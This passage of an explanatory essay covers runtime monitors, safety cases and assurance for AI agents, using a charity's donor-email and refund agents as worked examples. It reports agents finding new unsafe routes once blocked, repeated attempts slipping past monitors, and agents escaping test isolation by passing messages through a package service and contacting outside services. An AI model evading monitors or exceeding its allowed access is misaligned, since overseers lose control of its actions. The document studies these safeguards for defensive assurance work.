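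The strongest of these limits is to give the agent no way to send data, but an agent that can't send email can't answer donors. Staff would have to send every reply, so the charity would be paying for review again. If the charity wants the agent to work alone, it needs a rule that permits some emails and blocks others.

### One rule, step by step

A rule about single actions isn't enough. Emailing Mrs Patel is fine when the agent has read only her record, and risky when it has just read Mr Hughes's. The charity therefore needs a rule about sequences: *after the agent reads a donor's record, it may email only that donor, until the software clears the agent's memory.* In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule for each donor d is

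always (read(d) → (every send goes to address(d), until clear))

Here "until" allows for the possibility that the software never clears the memory, in which case the restriction stays in force.

A runtime monitor can enforce this by keeping a short list of donors. When the agent requests a donor's record, the monitor adds that donor to the list. When the agent tries to send an email, the monitor allows it only if the address belongs to every donor on the list. Clearing the agent's memory empties the list.

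| Step | The agent's request | Donors on the list | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read Mrs Patel's record | None | Allow, and add Patel |
| 2 | Email Mrs Patel | Patel | Allow |
| 3 | Read Mr Hughes's record | Patel | Allow, and add Hughes |
| 4 | Email Mrs Patel | Patel, Hughes | Block |
| 5 | Clear memory | Patel, Hughes | Allow, and empty the list |
| 6 | Read Mrs Patel's record | None | Allow, and add Patel |
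| 7 | Email Mrs Patel | Patel | Allow |

The email in step 4 may have been a harmless thank-you note. The monitor doesn't check the email's contents, so it needs no rule for what counts as a leak, but it sometimes blocks harmless emails.

To prove this, suppose an email contains something the agent learned from Mr Hughes's record. The agent must have read that record since its memory was last clear, so Mr Hughes is on the list, and the monitor lets the email go only to his address. The proof assumes that the agent can learn about donors only by reading records through the monitor. This assumption fails if Mrs Patel mentions Mr Hughes's illness in an email, and the agent can then repeat it to somebody else. The proof also assumes that clearing the memory erases everything, including any notes the agent has saved in a file.

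### What enforcement costs

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they say the guarantees in this literature cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. In one study of a household agent, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third.

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task. Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. An agent that refuses everything scores zero. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. When the monitor blocked one unsafe approach, the agents found another. Dantas and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax".

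A monitor that blocks most unsafe actions is also less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes ten of them has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The charity would do better to treat the first block as a warning, stop the agent and hand the email to a member of staff.

These figures are uncertain. The verifier tax comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. An agent that understands the rules and takes them into account when planning might lose much less. The basic problem will probably remain, because a monitor that stops a bad action still can't supply a good one.

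### Harm that passes every check

Suppose a fraudster writes to the charity as Mr Hughes and says that his email address has changed. The agent updates the address, reads Mr Hughes's record and sends a summary of his gifts to the address now on file. The monitor allows every step because none breaks the rule. The charity could add a rule that nobody receives personal details at a new address until they have confirmed the change from the old one. That would stop this fraud but also lock out donors who have lost access to their old account. No proof about the monitor would have revealed the gap, because the monitor met its specification.

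The monitor runs on an operating system and a processor, and a flaw in either may also let a program bypass the monitor and cause harm. Even the proofs for seL4 assume that the hardware and some of the code are correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", partly because people use the term to mean such different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026.

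Guarantees about each agent separately may also fail to prevent harm when the agents work together. Suppose the charity runs two agents. One can read donors' records and save files in a shared folder, but can't send email. The other can read the folder and send email, but can't access the records. Each obeys the rule that no agent may both read records and write to outsiders, but the first can copy all the records into the folder and the second can email them out. To prevent this, the monitor would have to track the data from one agent to the other, for example by labelling each file with the donors whose records went into it.

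Software libraries have the same problem. Suppose one library unpacks compressed files and another reads the result, and each has a proof that it never crashes on inputs under 64 MB. A 1 MB compressed file can unpack to several hundred MB, so the second library may receive an input that its proof doesn't cover. To combine the two proofs, an engineer has to show that the first library's output always satisfies the assumptions of the second proof. One line of code that rejects any unpacked file of 64 MB or more would ensure this.

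## Combining proofs and tests into a decision to deploy

When the charity has to decide whether to deploy an agent, it may have a proof about its payment software, a set of test results and a monitor, but no obvious way to combine them. A safety case does this in a single argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope (which system, used for what), objectives (what counts as safe enough), arguments and evidence.

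### A case for a refund agent

Suppose the charity wants an agent to refund donations that people made by mistake, such as a £50 gift that went through twice. The charity expects 4,000 requests a year. The trustees will accept the agent if wrong refunds cost no more than £1,000 a year on average, and no more than £5,000 in total before staff stop the agent.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
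| --- | --- | --- |
| No refund exceeds £200, and no day's refunds exceed £1,000 | A proof that the payment software refuses anything larger | Every payment goes through this software, which runs as the proof's model says |
| The agent wrongly pays fewer than 1 request in 1,000 | No wrong payments on 3,000 of last year's requests, drawn at random (95% confidence) | Requests stay similar, the model doesn't change, and staff marked the tests correctly |
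| Staff soon find out if the agent gets worse | A monitor that sends a random quarter of refunds to staff the same day, and switches the agent off at the first wrong one | The draw includes every refund, and staff recognise a wrong one |

The proof alone would allow losses of £1,000 a day, or £365,000 a year. The tests alone would allow about four wrong refunds a year but put no limit on what each one costs. Together they limit the average loss to about 4 × £200, or £800 a year.

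The £5,000 limit doesn't depend on the tests, so it still holds if donors' requests change. Each wrong refund has a three in four chance of being missed by the draw, so the chance of missing 21 in a row is 0.75^21, or about 0.2%. If the draw misses no more than 20, they cost at most £4,000, and the day staff find a wrong refund adds at most £1,000.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making every step of such an argument deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. The refund case doesn't meet this standard if the bank charges £15 for each refund. The average loss rises only to £860, but the worst-case loss can then exceed £5,000, so the charity has to lower its caps. The refund case also omits donors whom the agent wrongly turns away.

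### Doubts that add up and safeguards that fail together

The trustees need all three sub-claims to hold, so they add up their doubts. Suppose they allow 5% for the test result, 1% for a payment route that bypasses the software, 2% for staff who miss a wrong refund and 0.2% for bad luck in the draw. (Treating the test's 95% confidence as a degree of belief is a simplification.) The total is 8.2%, so they can be at least 91.8% confident in the whole case, however the doubts are related. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 92.0%.

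Independence matters far more when either of two safeguards would be enough to prevent an accident. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the other, both fail once in a million uses. If a single fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can also disable both, they fail together about 101 times in a million. Removing every other fault from both safeguards would reduce this only to 100.

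The refund agent's payment log could contain a shared fault of this kind. If the software adds up the day's refunds from the log, and the monitor makes its random draw from the same log, a refund missing from the log is left out of both the total and the draw.

OpenAI met a similar problem in July 2026, in the incident that also affected Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures, describes how the company had separated its agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both barriers through an internal service that supplied software packages. They left files there as messages to one another and used the service to reach the internet.

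Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that systems with diverse safeguards are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much the diversity helps in a particular case. Until someone shows how much it helps here, the charity can safely claim only one failure in 1,000, the rate for a single safeguard.

### Doubt about the assumptions

A proof that limits the risk to one in a million gives the risk if its assumptions are true. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write the overall probability of a disaster X as

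P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. If the charity is 99% sure of the assumptions, the first term is about one in a million. The second is 1% multiplied by the chance of disaster when the assumptions are false, which the proof leaves completely open. If disaster is then certain, the total is just over 1%. If disaster has a chance of one in 1,000 even then, the total is about 11 in a million.

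| Improvement | Highest overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.0001% |
| A proof with a bound 1,000 times lower | 1.0000% |
| Assumptions believed at 99.9% instead of 99% | 0.1001% |
| A backup that stops nine in ten disasters, whatever their cause | 0.1000% |

Once the failure probability given by the proof is far below the probability that its assumptions are wrong, tightening the proof barely reduces the overall risk. The charity would do better to look for a forgotten payment key or add a backup that relies on different assumptions. More proof work is still worthwhile if it removes an assumption, as Claude's proofs about compiled code removed the assumption that the compiler was correct.

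Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but it doesn't show that the payment software in the proof matches the software the charity runs.

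The 99% is itself a judgement. As a rough guide to how often published arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depended on the calculations. Neither figure transfers directly to software proofs, but both make a one-in-a-million chance that a proof is flawed look optimistic.

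Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher, so extra uncertainty is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than the estimate, though in principle it could be lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who said in a talk that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole was below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that, so nobody should use 10^−40 as the risk, though this doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by an independent route would reduce the doubt, for the same reason that an independent safeguard reduces risk.

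### Two traditions of assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how much anyone may rely on a component they can't understand.

The dependability perspective comes from aircraft, railways and reactors. It requires the people responsible for a system to understand almost completely how it works, what could go wrong and why the protections are enough. A large neural network can't meet this standard, because nobody designed its weights and testing covers only a tiny part of the situations it might encounter. Engineers may still use the network, but a simpler system has to guard it. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a radar and a model of how the car slows down, so engineers can give strong assurance for it on a motorway even if a network does the driving.

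The trustworthiness perspective allows some trust in learned components, based on how people train, test, analyse and restrict them. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end but see merit in both, and suggest combining them. For example, a self-driving car might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car hard, perhaps causing a collision from behind. A second network could detect the object earlier and move the car into another lane. This network doesn't need a proof of safety as long as it reduces how often the car needs the emergency brake.

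Under the dependability perspective, a large model could propose actions but carry out only those that an understood guard permits. The refund agent's £5,000 limit meets this standard because it holds however the model behaves. The £1,000 average doesn't, because it depends on the model behaving in use as it did in 3,000 tests. Someone in the trustworthiness tradition could accept the test evidence for small refunds and demand much more for large ones.

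In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge developers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This is good advice for the charity, which knows what its agent is for. It helps a company that releases a general assistant much less, because nobody can list the hazards of every use in advance, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for such systems are weak. But they overstate the problem when they describe language models as completely unpredictable, since assessor programs can already predict fairly well which questions a model will get right.

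### What developers do now

OpenAI described its combination of safeguards on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
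| Internal deployment | Staff work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, as the dependability perspective recommends, because it says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. As the model reaches more people, OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour, which is the least trustworthy kind of evidence from that perspective. This shift is hard to avoid because a useful product needs access to the outside world, but it makes safety depend heavily on the tests between the stages.

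OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. Deciding to intervene can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now halts a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the slowest step in responding to that kind of incident.

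OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) offers templates for building safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence can include formal proofs, experiments, expert judgement and records from real use. The paper applies the method to a government system that evaluates tenders. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using somebody else's model can't freeze the version it assessed, since the supplier may change the model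 without notice. In the refund case, such a change would make the 3,000 tests out of date, but the proof about the payment software would still hold.

In a trial published in August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) took the perspective of a customer, an imagined robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. They used a safety case published by Google DeepMind as one component of the firm's own case, and tested a method for showing that the decision-maker understands the argument. The exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the paperwork. One challenge they raised was that the agent's code may already be in robots the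 firm has sold, where even a 35-second halt would come too late. They also found that developers don't currently give customers the component cases they would need.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster. The voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, comes closer to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it must submit a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed and which conditions would undermine their reasoning. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and may estimate the risk in words instead of numbers.

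The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Providers must test systems for these uses against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, with thresholds chosen to suit the system's purpose. Neither the Act nor the code requires a formal proof or a sound bound.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for what the EU calls systemic risks and the catastrophic risks covered by a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed to review at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

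### Who has to prove what

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system. By contrast, companies sell most software unless somebody shows that it is harmful. Who bears the burden often decides whether a system is deployed, because neither side can prove much about rare disasters.

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers led by Roger Boisjoly warned against launching in the cold. They had no large statistical trials, and Boisjoly later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, which they couldn't do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws on this case to argue that people should act on a worse possible disaster at a lower probability, and that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when waiting is itself a choice.

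One objection is that anybody could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. The essay replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection only for people who give those estimates some weight, and there is no large sample of past disasters to check them against.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also requires deciding how much evidence to demand. A regulator who demanded direct evidence that a system would cause fewer than one catastrophe in a billion hours would in effect ban it, because no feasible test could supply that evidence. If the regulator names no figure, the developer decides what is enough. OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that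 the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

Developers sometimes argue instead that a new system is no riskier than what people already use. This is reasonable when the old system is known to be safe enough, but Lee and colleagues warn that many AI systems are compared with people or programs that nobody ever certified. Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each new release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the eighth new release could be more than twice as risky as the original.

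The amount of evidence required before deployment should depend on who bears the loss. The charity's trustees can accept a possible loss of £5,000 on modest evidence because the money is theirs to manage. A developer whose model could help somebody cause a pandemic is accepting a risk for people who had no say, so outsiders have a strong claim to set the limit on that risk and check the evidence.

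### When the decision comes first

People can also use a safety case to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

Barrett and colleagues warn that a case can look coherent because its writers left out awkward facts. They suggest asking whether the case holds only because somebody drew the system's boundary too narrowly, and whether it includes the views of experts who disagree. AI makes the problem worse, since a language model can write a persuasive case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that whoever decides whether to deploy should list what they don't understand, say whether the decision depends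 on it, and defend the case without help from an AI. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

The best reply to the objection is that a written case gives critics something more definite to attack than an unexplained decision does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accordingly describes safety cases as defensible arguments. The reply works only if critics can see the evidence and the decision can still change. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's review can end in a refusal to deploy. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry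 it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

The charity can guard against the same temptation by writing down before the tests which results would stop the launch. One wrong payment among the 3,000 test requests would raise the 95% bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the possible average loss to over £1,250 a year. If the trustees then raised their limit to £1,500, anyone who had read the original case could ask them to justify the change.
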